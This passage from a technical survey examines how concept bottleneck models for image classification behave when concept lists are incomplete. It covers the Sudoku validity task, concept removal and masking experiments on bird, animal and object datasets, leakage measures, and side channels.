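The second task of Skirzyński and colleagues has no missing concepts. The model takes an image of a completed Sudoku board, with printed and handwritten digits, and predicts whether the solution is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that group contains every digit from 1 to 9. The board is valid if all 27 are true, so the label is their AND.

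With a complete list, the danger is that small detection errors accumulate. On a valid board, a single wrong concept makes the board look invalid. If each detector is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)^27.

For ε = 1%, this is 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%. To mislabel only 1% of valid boards, each detector could make a mistake on at most about one board in 2,700. Invalid boards are easier to label correctly, since each breaks at least two constraints and detecting one is enough.

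This estimate depends on whether the detectors fail independently. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) derives limits for labels assembled from several parts without assuming that the parts fail independently. With 27 detectors that each have 1% error, the share of boards containing an error can range from 1%, if all the detectors fail on the same boards, to 27%, if no two fail on the same board.

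In the experiment, the detectors' errors often occurred on the same boards, probably because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. At 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, the CBM detected 97.5% of constraints correctly. Independent errors at that rate would affect about half of all boards, but only 25% had a wrong concept. At 10 pixels per cell, the accuracy was 92.3%, and 59% of boards had a wrong concept instead of the 89% that independence implies. Treating errors in the 81 digits as independent predicts these shares more accurately. The CBM read 99.7% of digits correctly at the higher resolution and 98.9% at the lower one, which implies errors on 22% and 59% of boards.

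Earlier work on visual Sudoku ran into the same limit. *SATNet*, a neural network layer that learns logical rules, had to complete puzzles from pictures of digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that SATNet's digit reader was 99.2% accurate, but the chance of reading all of about 36 given digits correctly was only 74.8%. *A-NeSI* (2022) tested methods for judging whether 9 × 9 grids were valid, and only its own method did better than guessing.

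### Work saved on the Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much of a person's checking a model could replace, using a method from *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024). The model labels a board only when its confidence is high enough to meet a target accuracy, here 99%. For the other boards, a person verifies individual concepts, starting with those most likely to settle the label. The work saved is the share of boards the model ends up labelling, minus the average share of the 27 concepts that a person verified per board.

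| Model | 50 pixels, no checks | 50 pixels, up to 3 checks | 50 pixels, unlimited checks | 10 pixels, no checks | 10 pixels, up to 3 checks | 10 pixels, unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 2.6% | | | 4.3% | | |
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Embedding model | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
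| Energy-based CBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

The ranking of the concept-based models is uncertain because many of these averages have standard errors of around ten points, but their lead over the unconstrained network is clear. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the network struggles because it must learn the whole validity rule at once. It also had much less to learn from, since it received only one label for each of the 600 training boards, while the CBM also received 27 concept annotations per board.

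However, the comparison is not well matched, because the two networks have different architectures. The CBM's encoder pools information separately over each row, column and block, so its structure already reflects the 27 constraints. The unconstrained network is a general image network applied to the grid of digits. Part of the difference may come from the architecture rather than the concepts. Testing a network with the same pooling but no concept annotations would show how large that part is.

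Before any checks, lower resolution reduced the CBM's saved work by 21 points. With no limit on checks, its coverage, the share of boards labelled, was 88.5% at either resolution, because a person can correct the wrong concepts that blurred digits cause. Saved work is still lower at the lower resolution because the person has to do more checking.

Even then, the CBM leaves about 11% of boards unlabelled, although the true concepts determine every label. At the higher resolution, 42% of the boards it set aside would stay undecided even if a person verified all 27 concepts. This time the label predictor is the cause. A linear rule can represent AND, but the logistic regression learned it imperfectly and gave boards with two broken constraints an 89% probability of being valid. In tasks like this, people know the rule and can write it into the model. Skirzyński and colleagues did so in a further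 test and flipped up to 30% of the training labels. The CBM with the fixed rule lost no accuracy, while the learned label predictor lost about 5 points and the unconstrained network about 20.

### From robots to real tasks

The size of these effects depends on settings that the researchers chose. New feet occur on 40% of the test robots because the test sample contains all ten shapes equally often. If only 10% of robots had new feet, the corrected CBM with the discovered list would score about 90.5%, based on its accuracy on each group. That would exceed the unconstrained network's 88%, although the network would probably improve too. The two-point deficit therefore doesn't indicate how much accuracy a model would lose from a missing concept in, say, medicine.

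The causes are more likely to carry over to real tasks. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to hold wherever a real task shares the mechanism behind it. Their example of a real task like Sudoku is document checking, where an application is valid only if many conditions hold at once.

Full correction can also mislead, as it did with one joint model on the knee x-rays. Skirzyński and colleagues trained CBMs on three concept lists produced or annotated by AI systems, and full correction made all the models less accurate, in one case reducing accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. They then replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding didn't change which concepts were predicted to be present, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the models had depended on leakage in the unrounded values.

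The same happened with photographs. In a single run on images of 25 CUB species, full correction raised the accuracy of a CBM with human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of a CBM with automatically annotated concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images, correction raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with concepts annotated by clinicians and lowered it slightly with automatic ones.

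On real images too, correcting the concepts in an independently trained CBM cannot make up for the missing ones. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and compared such a CBM with a model that had a large side channel. After several corrections, the side-channel model was more accurate than the CBM with all 22 concepts corrected.

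## Removing concepts from bird, animal and object datasets

Photographs have no labelling rule, so researchers usually make a concept list incomplete by deleting some of its concepts, as Espinosa Zarlenga did with CUB. The measured loss of accuracy depends on what they delete, how they choose it and whether they retrain the model.

### Retraining and masking

Researchers can train a new model without a concept to measure how accurate a model can be with only the remaining concepts. They can also keep a trained model and mask the concept, which means replacing its value with a fixed number, usually 0. This measures how much that particular model relies on the concept.

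Masking a concept and training a model without it can give very different results when concepts overlap. Suppose a yellow crown and a yellow throat always occur together, and a trained model gives the crown a weight of 4 for the yellow-headed blackbird and the throat a weight of 0. The other concepts add 2 to the blackbird's total and 3 to that of a similar species. With the crown, the blackbird's total is 6, so the model correctly predicts the blackbird. Masking the crown cuts that total to 2, so the model predicts the wrong species. A model trained without the crown can give the throat a weight of 4 and lose no accuracy.

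A label predictor with some inputs fixed at 0 is still a rule that uses only the remaining concepts. Training could in principle find this rule or a better one, so if the encoder stays the same,

loss after ideal retraining ≤ loss after masking.

Masking therefore gives an upper limit on the accuracy lost to a missing concept, and the limit can be far too high.

Researchers also have to decide what to delete and in which order:

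| What they delete | What they do next | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random single concepts | Retrain | Accuracy that a typical shorter list supports |
| Random groups, such as all wing colours | Retrain | Accuracy without whole kinds of information |
| Least useful concepts first | Retrain | How short a list can be before accuracy suffers |
| Most useful concepts first | Retrain | How well the other concepts can replace the best ones |
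| Most useful concepts first | Mask | How few concepts provide most of one model's evidence |

An experiment that deletes concepts at random needs many draws to find the best combinations. In the five-concept example of John and colleagues, only two of the ten pairs of concepts determine the label. Those two pairs give 100% accuracy, but the average over all ten is 60%. Five independent random draws would miss both pairs about a third of the time.

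### Training on parts of the CUB list

*Concept Embedding Models* includes an early retraining experiment of this kind. The researchers drew five random subsets of each size from CUB's 112 concepts, trained every model on each subset with the same settings as before, and averaged the results for each size.

Hard and soft CBMs lost accuracy as concepts were removed. The accuracy of the embedding model and the hybrid CBM, a CBM with a side channel, barely changed, because both can carry information about the species that the remaining concept values do not contain. The embedding model identified 77.1% of the birds with all 112 concepts and 76.8% with 28. The hybrid CBM identified 77.2% with 28 concepts.

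The hybrid CBM scored only 70.7% with the full list of concepts, more than six points lower than with 28, a quarter of the list. The difference is probably an accident of training. The 95% interval for its accuracy with the full list, 64.3% to 77.7%, includes the result with 28 concepts.

Removing concepts also shrank the bottleneck. The embedding model uses 16 numbers per concept, so its bottleneck went from 1,792 units to 448, and the researchers gave the hybrid CBM the same number of units. The smaller bottleneck could itself have lowered accuracy, but this hardly matters for these two models because they lost so little. In a further test with 28 concepts, the researchers cut the vectors to two numbers each, leaving 56 units. An unconstrained network with the same number of units was less than 1.5 points better than the embedding model.

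The hard and soft CBMs also predicted concepts less accurately when the concept list was shorter. Joint training may be the reason. When the list lacks information that would help identify the species, the label loss can push the predicted values of the remaining concepts away from their annotations so that they encode the missing information.

In a similar experiment four years later, Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of CUB concepts for soft CBMs trained in different ways. Independently trained CBMs lost the most accuracy. Their label predictors learn from true concept values, so the encoder cannot adapt its outputs to supply information the label predictor lacks. Of the available CUB curves, theirs comes closest to measuring the effect of missing concepts alone.

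Even this curve combines two effects, because concepts that add no information about the species can still protect against the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the profiles of two species differ in five concepts, and the encoder gets each of them wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote over the five confuses the two species only about 0.1% of the time. If only one of the five is kept, its true value still separates the species perfectly, but the model now confuses them 5% of the time. A list can therefore remain complete while the accuracy of a CBM that uses it falls.

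### Incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2

Several papers now use fixed, incomplete versions of these datasets as benchmarks. For CUB-Incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which left 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds in this version, compared with 73.3% for a hybrid CBM trained to do well after full correction.

CUB-Incomplete and the 28-concept test of 2022 both keep about a quarter of the original material, but deleting whole groups is much harsher than deleting single concepts. If every group had four concepts, keeping 28 of the 112 at random would leave at least one concept in about 19 groups. CUB-Incomplete keeps only seven groups, so a model may have every concept for a bird's bill but none for its wings.

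Removing a single concept from a group may also leave accuracy unchanged. If every bird is either small, medium-sized or large, "large" is true exactly when the other two are false, so removing it loses no information. CUB's groups don't always work this way, because the selection of the 112 concepts had already dropped rare options. Still, overlap within groups makes removing single concepts at random seem less harmful than losing a whole property would be.

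CUB-Incomplete uses one of 1,184,040 possible choices of 7 groups out of 28, and a different choice could well be much easier or harder. A ranking of models on CUB-Incomplete therefore shows how well they perform with one particular gap in the concept list. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different CUB lists, so their study, described earlier, gives a better idea of how much the choice matters.

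The incomplete version of AwA2 keeps 9 of the 85 attributes, also chosen at random. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it highly incomplete, which is certainly true of the share deleted. Whether it is true of the information is less clear, because the true concepts still determine the animal unless two animals have identical profiles. If the 50 animals are equally common,

A\*(C) = number of different profiles / 50.

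Nine yes-or-no attributes allow 512 profiles. If the attributes were independent and each true for half of the animals, we would expect about 48 different profiles among the 50 animals, and the best accuracy from the concepts would be about 95%. Real attributes are unevenly split and overlap (animals with flippers usually swim), so the actual figure is lower, perhaps much lower. Anyone with the attribute table can find it by counting the different profiles, without training a model. The same works for CUB's species profiles, where A\*(C) is the number of different profiles divided by 200. For both datasets, A\*(C) would describe the remaining concepts better than the percentage deleted.

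In tests on the nine-attribute list, Espinosa Zarlenga found that jointly trained soft CBMs could be more accurate than independently trained ones before any concepts were corrected, if their training included an extra penalty for errors after full correction. However, their accuracy fell as correct concept values replaced the predicted ones, which is a sign of leakage in the predicted values.

### Deleting machine-generated concepts

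Deleting concepts has a very different effect when a language model wrote the list. In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) built a CBM for a setting in which new classes arrive in phases and the model can't keep images of the old ones. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for the important features of each class, things often seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. A second model, trained to match images with text, then scored how well each phrase fit each image, and these scores replaced human annotations.

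To test shorter lists, Javadi and colleagues deleted random parts of this stock of concepts and trained the model on the rest:

| Share of concepts kept | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.8% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 68.4% | 48.0% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 65.5% | 46.5% |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. Removing three quarters of the concepts lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on TinyImageNet. These accuracies are averages over all phases, including the early ones with few classes, so the loss on the full set of classes at the end may be larger.

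Redundancy explains most of this robustness. The full lists had 872 concepts for CIFAR-100 and 1,700 for TinyImageNet, so a quarter of each list is still about 218 and 425 concepts, respectively. Redundancy is also expected mathematically, because each concept value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations in the last layer of a fixed image network, a ResNet-18. No more than 512 such sums can be linearly independent, so at least 360 of the 872 CIFAR-100 concepts are exact linear combinations of the others, however different their names are. A label predictor free to use any weights could lose those concepts without losing any accuracy.

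This model's label predictor is more constrained, because training limits it to between 35 and 55 non-zero weights per class. That may be why accuracy begins to fall slightly even when more than 512 concepts remain.

The list also contained few obvious duplicates. Before training, Javadi and colleagues had removed any phrase whose meaning, according to a text model, was too close to that of another phrase or a class name. On lists that grow over 20 phases, this filter cut the number of concepts almost in half. Evidently, concepts with different names can still carry much the same information about an image.

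The explanations changed more than the accuracy did. For the tree swallow in CUB, the model trained on the full list had relied on "blue head" and "small, forked tail". After a random half of the concepts was removed, it used "blue eyes" and "small, rounded body" instead. Javadi and colleagues regard these as sensible related concepts. But tree swallows have dark eyes, so "blue eyes" probably helps classification by responding to the blue feathers around the eyes rather than to eye color.

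It is unclear whether CUB's human-annotated list can also shrink to a quarter of its length without much loss of accuracy. Javadi and colleagues give no accuracies for shorter lists on CUB, and another of their experiments suggests that bird species need more specific concepts. When they replaced GPT-3's concepts with ones from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, accuracy fell by only one to two points on CIFAR-100 and by less than one on TinyImageNet. On CUB, it fell from 62–66% to 24–28%. General knowledge is enough to tell a lorry from a tulip, but many of CUB's birds differ only in details such as the colour of a patch of feathers.

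### Deletion and insertion curves

*CBM-Bench* contains the most extensive masking experiment. Alshami and colleagues tested six models with annotated concepts on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, which contains photographs of common objects and their parts. They used the masking procedure described earlier, ranking the concepts separately for each class. The deletion curve shows accuracy as they masked concepts, starting with the highest-ranked, and the insertion curve shows accuracy as they restored them in the same order.

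Two features of this procedure make deletion curves steep. First, each class has its own ranking, so an image loses the concepts that matter most for its true class before any others, while the scores of rival classes may hardly change. Second, a hard CBM codes an absent concept as 0, so masking "black wing" on a blackbird gives the label predictor the same input as for a bird without black wings, rather than marking the wing's colour as unknown. Masking a concept that is already absent changes nothing.

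The area under a deletion curve is the average accuracy over the whole process. Dividing it by the accuracy before any deletion makes models with different starting accuracies comparable. A model whose accuracy fell to zero in a straight line would have a ratio of 0.5. In the table, the ratio is in brackets after the average accuracy.

| Model | Concept values | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
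|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | soft | 9.7% (0.14) | 6.2% (0.09) | 11.1% (0.14) |
| Minimal CBM | soft | 11.4% (0.15) | 8.9% (0.12) | 14.3% (0.17) |
| Embedding model | vectors | 46.5% (0.64) | 50.2% (0.67) | 41.7% (0.51) |
| Autoregressive CBM | hard | 8.8% (0.12) | 1.0% (0.11) | 12.7% (0.22) |
| Stochastic CBM, version A | hard | 7.1% (0.10) | 1.0% (0.10) | 19.1% (0.27) |
| Stochastic CBM, version G | hard | 7.4% (0.10) | 0.8% (0.08) | 11.2% (0.22) |

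The minimal CBM is designed to limit each unit to information about its own concept. The autoregressive CBM predicts each concept using earlier ones, and the two stochastic CBMs model how concepts vary together.

Every model except the embedding model loses most of its accuracy after a small share of the deletions. The embedding model loses accuracy far more slowly, so its evidence is spread over many concept vectors. On CUB, the embedding model and the stochastic CBMs all have 73% accuracy before any deletion, so accuracy before deletion does not reveal this difference.

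Alshami and colleagues conclude that hard CBMs depend more sharply on a few concepts than soft ones do, but only the CUB results support this. On PartImageNet, the hard CBMs have by far the smallest areas, mainly because their accuracy starts at only 9 to 10%. Relative to that starting accuracy, it falls about as fast as the ordinary soft CBM's. On Pascal-Part, accuracy falls more slowly for all three hard CBMs than for the ordinary soft one.

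Alshami and colleagues also tested five models that find their own concepts, mostly by splitting the output of a large image model into thousands of components. Accuracy again usually collapsed after the first few deletions, except for a model called CFM on CUB and PartImageNet. On Pascal-Part, several models kept some accuracy even after nearly all their concepts were gone. When every input is 0, a linear label predictor gives every image the same class, so a deletion curve can end at the accuracy of that constant guess instead of at zero.

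### Two meanings of completeness

*CBM-Bench* treats a steep deletion curve and a quick recovery during insertion as signs of high "output completeness". A steep curve means that a trained model's predictions depend mostly on a few concepts, whether or not those concepts are enough to determine the label. Output completeness is therefore a different property from the completeness of a concept set.

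PartImageNet's concept list is far from complete, yet the three hard CBMs on this dataset have the smallest deletion areas in the comparison, which would make them the most output-complete. Their insertion areas indicate the opposite, at about 0.10 compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on CUB, because these models never exceed 10% accuracy.

Conversely, a model with a complete concept list can get a poor output-completeness score. Suppose the list contains ten exact copies of a concept that determines the label, so any one copy would make it complete. If training spreads the weight evenly over all ten, accuracy may stay high until most of them are masked, which gives the model a poor score. A designer who wants a robust model might prefer this one, although its explanations would be longer.

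### Searching for a small sufficient set

Deleting concepts can also show which ones a model could do without. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a CBM that learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others, and which exclude each other, and uses these relations to correct doubtful concept values. For instance, if an encoder gives a high probability that a wing is black, the model can raise the probability that the wing is dark.

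These relations affect which concepts are worth keeping, because the model can reconstruct some of them from the rest. Sui and colleagues score each concept by multiplying two averages over the validation data. The first is how strongly a small change in the concept's value affects the raw score of the correct class. The second, called the anchor, is

(1 − support from related concepts) × (1 − uncertainty),

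with both quantities between 0 and 1. The anchor is high when the encoder is confident about a concept and the other concepts provide little evidence about it. Suppose two concepts affect the label equally and both have an uncertainty of 0.1. If the support is 0.75 for one and 0.2 for the other, their anchors are 0.23 and 0.72, so the second gets more than three times the score. A greedy search then uses the scores to look for a small set from which the model can reconstruct the other concepts and predict the label.

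Sui and colleagues report that the concept sets they found, both for whole tasks and for single classes, kept the accuracy of the full model. Unlike a ranking based only on each concept's effect on the label, the method accounts for overlap between concepts. But its greedy search cannot guarantee the smallest possible set, for the reasons Cover and Van Campenhout gave. The method leaves people fewer concepts to read or check afterwards, but it doesn't save much annotation, because the model needs labels for all the concepts to learn how they are related.

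### Missing concepts and wrong concepts

Corrupting a concept by randomly flipping its values lowers accuracy no more than removing it does, provided the label predictor has learned how reliable each concept is. Suppose a single yes-or-no concept determines a label that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If someone flips half of the concept's values at random, the values carry no information about the label, so a predictor trained on them does no better than one without the concept. If someone flips only 30%, the predictor can still be right 70% of the time.

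A model that has already been trained lacks this protection. If its label predictor learned from correct concept values, flipping all of them reduces accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A wrong concept can therefore do more harm than a missing one, unless the model can detect that it is unreliable. During training, Sui and colleagues replace some concept values with the opposite of the truth and set the uncertainty of those values to the maximum, which stops them from influencing other concepts. The model learns to treat them as missing and to reconstruct them.

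Park and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied errors in the annotations used for training and found that a small, susceptible subset of concepts caused most of the loss in accuracy. The steep deletion curves also show a few concepts causing most of the damage, but these need not be the same concepts. A concept is susceptible if wrong annotations harm the encoder's ability to detect it unusually badly, whereas it ranks high on a deletion curve if the label predictor gives it a lot of weight. In the robot benchmark, the knees mattered greatly for the label although the encoder could not detect them at all, so a concept can be important without being easy to detect.

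With machine-generated concept lists, random errors in the training scores reduce accuracy about as little as deleting concepts does. When Javadi and colleagues added noise as strong as the signal to the scores that link images and concepts, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on TinyImageNet, less than when three quarters of the concepts were deleted. Independent errors on many thousands of images largely average out during training, but a systematic mistake, such as a phrase that the scoring model always misinterprets, would not.

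### Reporting a removal experiment

Much of the uncertainty in these results comes from missing details that would be easy to report. Readers need to know whether researchers deleted single concepts or groups, how many subsets they tried, and which parts of the model they retrained. Papers should also report the spread between subsets separately from the spread between training runs, because an error bar for five runs on one set of 28 concepts doesn't measure how the results would change with a different set of 28.

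A removal curve is also much easier to interpret when plotted with two other lines. The first is the accuracy of an unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same images. If the bottleneck shrinks as concepts are removed, this network should shrink too. The second is A\*(C) for the remaining concepts, which for CUB's species profiles and AwA2 requires only counting the distinct profiles. Where the curve falls but A\*(C) does not, removing the concepts has not removed any necessary information, so the drop must come from the encoder's mistakes or the label predictor.

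When concepts are masked, the replacement value affects accuracy as much as the order in which they are masked. Depending on the model, a 0 can mean "absent" or "undecided", or it can produce a vector that never occurred in training. Repeating the test with each concept's average value instead of 0 would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the zeros. The plot should also include the starting accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the same class.

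Accuracy before any correction also doesn't show how much a model will benefit from corrections when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the same types of model on CUB with 112 concepts and with 22. Several that improved with corrections on the full list improved little or not at all on the short one, including an embedding model trained without simulated corrections and a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks researchers to report both accuracy and the effect of corrections at several degrees of incompleteness.

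## Information that bypasses the named concepts

A model with an incomplete concept list can match the accuracy of an unconstrained network if its label predictor also receives information about the label that the named concepts don't capture. The outputs for the named concepts may carry information beyond the concepts themselves (leakage), or extra units may feed the label predictor alongside them (a side channel). Both shrink the accuracy gap without making the concept list more complete.

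### More than one bit in a probability

Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage for one concept at a time. If C_i is the true value of concept i and Ĉ_i is the model's output for it, the output leaks label information when

I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).

Suppose a task has four equally common species and "black wing" is the only concept.

| Species | True value | Encoder's output | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
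| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits. The true concept supplies only 1 bit, so the best accuracy from it is 50%. The encoder's outputs all round to the correct answer, so its concept accuracy is 100%, but each species has a different output value, which supplies both bits. A linear label predictor can use both bits by giving each species a weight of 2q and a constant of −q², where q is the encoder's usual output for that species. The species with the highest score is then always the one whose q is closest to the encoder's actual output.

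Joint training strongly favors such a code. The intermediate outputs add an average of 0.44 bits to the concept loss, compared with outputs of exactly 0 and 1. With λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, this adds only about 0.004 bits to the training loss, while the label loss can fall by one bit.

Now suppose a person confirms that a bird of species B has a black wing and sets the value to 1. The label predictor switches from B to A. Both the concept and the label were right before the correction, but replacing 0.6 with 1 erased the information that separated the two species. Full correction can therefore make a leaky model less accurate.

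### The concept-to-label leakage score

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* turns the inequality into a score, concept-to-label leakage (CTL). Alshami and colleagues use it in this form:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)] / H(Y)).

A model's score is the average over its concepts. In the example with four species, it is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. Alshami and colleagues found that soft concepts leak more than hard ones, and that a model can have high concept and label accuracy and still leak. They also report that training for higher concept accuracy can reduce leakage.

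A low CTL score is weak evidence that little has leaked, because the score examines each concept alone. In the Trigonometric task, leakage raised a soft CBM's accuracy to 98%, although its concepts allow only 75%. The score for this task can be calculated exactly for an encoder whose outputs rise smoothly with the hidden numbers. Each of the first two outputs carries 0.28 bits about the label, against 0.19 bits for the true concept, and the third carries none, so the average excess is only 0.06. Yet the outputs together always determine the label, while the true concepts determine it in only half of the cases. Averaging can also hide a leak when there are many concepts. If one of 112 concept outputs encoded the entire label and the others leaked nothing, the score would be below 0.01.

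A high CTL score can also be misleading. If the output for "black wing" encodes whether the crown is yellow as well, CTL may rise even when "yellow crown" is already on the concept list and the label predictor gains no new information.

The score also measures only what the concept outputs contain, not what the label predictor uses. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated it for one training run of each of their robot models with the discovered concept list. The probabilistic CBM scored 0.108, the embedding model 0.098 and the ordinary CBM 0.052, although the ordinary CBM's label predictor had learned from true concept values and so could not have learned a code. The energy-based CBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image directly, so the information never passes through the outputs that CTL measures. Its low score therefore does not show that its predictions depend on the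 named concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage in two ways that don't require estimating mutual information. The first test retrains the model after shuffling the concept annotations among the images. The shuffled annotations keep their overall statistics but have no connection to the image or the label, so a model that still predicts the label well must be getting information about it some other way. This test measures how much a design can leak rather than how much a particular trained model does. The second test replaces a trained model's concept predictions with the correct values and checks whether accuracy drops. A CBM with machine-generated concepts leaked strongly because its label predictor read class information from the exact concept scores. The paper's own model, which learns how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

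### Units that predict a concept and encode much else

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

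Their minimal CBM, one of the models in the masking experiment described earlier, adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, each unit has a target of +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, and training penalises the squared distance from the target. The model also adds random noise to each unit, because tiny deviations from the target could otherwise still encode the species.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the design on five tasks, each with some properties left off the concept list. In MPI3D, which contains images of a robot arm, the label is an object's shape and the concepts are factors such as its colour and size. Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated scenes, also has shape as the label. For the three photograph datasets, they kept 64 of 143 machine-generated concepts for CIFAR-10, 12 groups of attributes for CUB and 20 of the 85 attributes for AwA2.

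They also measured how much each model's bottleneck reveals about the properties left off the list. One classifier predicts one of these properties from the true concepts alone, and another predicts it from the concepts and the bottleneck together. The score, shown in the last two columns, is the reduction in uncertainty from adding the bottleneck, divided by the property's entropy.

| Task | Unconstrained network | Ordinary CBM | Autoregressive CBM (hard) | Minimal CBM, strong penalty | Unnamed information, ordinary CBM | Unnamed information, minimal CBM |
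|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB | 77.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of leakage in this literature. An object's colour and size are very weak predictors of its shape, and two different models that restrict the concept values reach only 24 to 30% accuracy. The ordinary CBM identifies nearly every shape. Every model in the comparison predicts the named concepts perfectly on these two tasks, so a reader could not tell from the CBM's concept accuracy or its accuracy gap that the concepts are nearly useless for predicting the label.

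The results on photographs are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10 the strong penalty barely reduced the unnamed information, so the minimal CBM's 70.5% may still rely on leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing this information completely is difficult on varied images. On CUB and AwA2 the scores are small for every model, including the unconstrained network, but they could hardly be large. If the named concepts already remove 95% of the uncertainty about an unnamed property, no bottleneck can score above 5%.

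The score can also miss leakage of the label itself. On Shapes3D, it tracks the colours of the floor and walls. With a weak penalty, the minimal CBM scored only 2.5% but still identified every shape.

In intervention tests, replacing several of the ordinary CBM's predicted concepts with correct values sometimes increased its error. Minimal CBMs with weak or medium penalties improved most, except on AwA2, where all the models responded almost identically. Almudévar and colleagues argue that a loss of label accuracy under the stronger penalty should not count against a model, because it shows that the predictions depend less on unnamed information. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find out what can be predicted from the concepts, but less so for someone who has to use the predictions.

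### Side channels

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* points out that models with a side channel, such as the hybrid CBMs in earlier sections, often match the accuracy of black boxes whatever concepts they use. They can do this because a flexible side channel can learn any relationship between image and label without the concepts.

The paper measures reliance on the side channel with the Sidechannel Independence Score, which compares two predictions for each input. The first is the model's normal prediction. The second averages the model's predictions over side-channel values from the training data, so that the side channel no longer depends on the input. The score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. A score of 1 means the side channel never changes the answer, and training can raise the score by penalising disagreement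 between the two predictions. The paper reports that existing models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels.

The score is easy to estimate, though less precisely than the paper states. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but Hoeffding's inequality, which it cites, gives about 56% to 64%.

A model can rely heavily on a side channel even when its concept list is complete. In the XOR task, two concepts determine the label, but a linear predictor can't compute it from them. If the model has a side channel, it will use that to supply the answer. A more flexible label predictor would remove the need for the side channel, but its rule would be harder to read.

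### Side channels that repeat the concepts

Ideally, a side channel would carry only what the concept list lacks. But training does not enforce this, and if the side channel also encodes the named concepts, the label predictor can ignore the concept predictions. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this concept-residual overlap. They found substantial overlap in standard side-channel models on CelebA, CIFAR-100, AwA2, CUB and the knee x-rays. Minimising the mutual information between the side channel and the concepts restored the models' reliance on concepts and their response to corrections, without reducing predictive performance.

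*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, describes the method and gives detailed results. An auxiliary network learns to predict the side channel's values from the concepts. The method then compares how well the network predicts matching pairs, where the concepts and side-channel values come from the same image, with how well it predicts mismatched pairs. If matching pairs are easier to predict, the side channel contains information about the concepts. The difference estimates an upper limit on the mutual information between the side channel and the concepts, and the main model's training loss includes this estimate as a penalty.

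To test how much the model relied on the concepts and the side channel, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones, then with those of a randomly chosen image. In a third test, they replaced the side channel's values with random ones. The concepts for CIFAR-100 were its 20 superclasses, each containing five classes. Knowing the superclass still leaves five candidates, so the concepts alone allow at most 20% accuracy.

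| Concepts | Model | Own predictions | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | No side channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | |
| | Plain side channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| | With penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB, species profiles | No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | |
| | Plain side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| | With penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
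| CUB, single photographs | No side channel | 47% | 37% | 2% | |
| | Plain side channel | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
| | With penalty | 73% | 75% | 54% | 5% |

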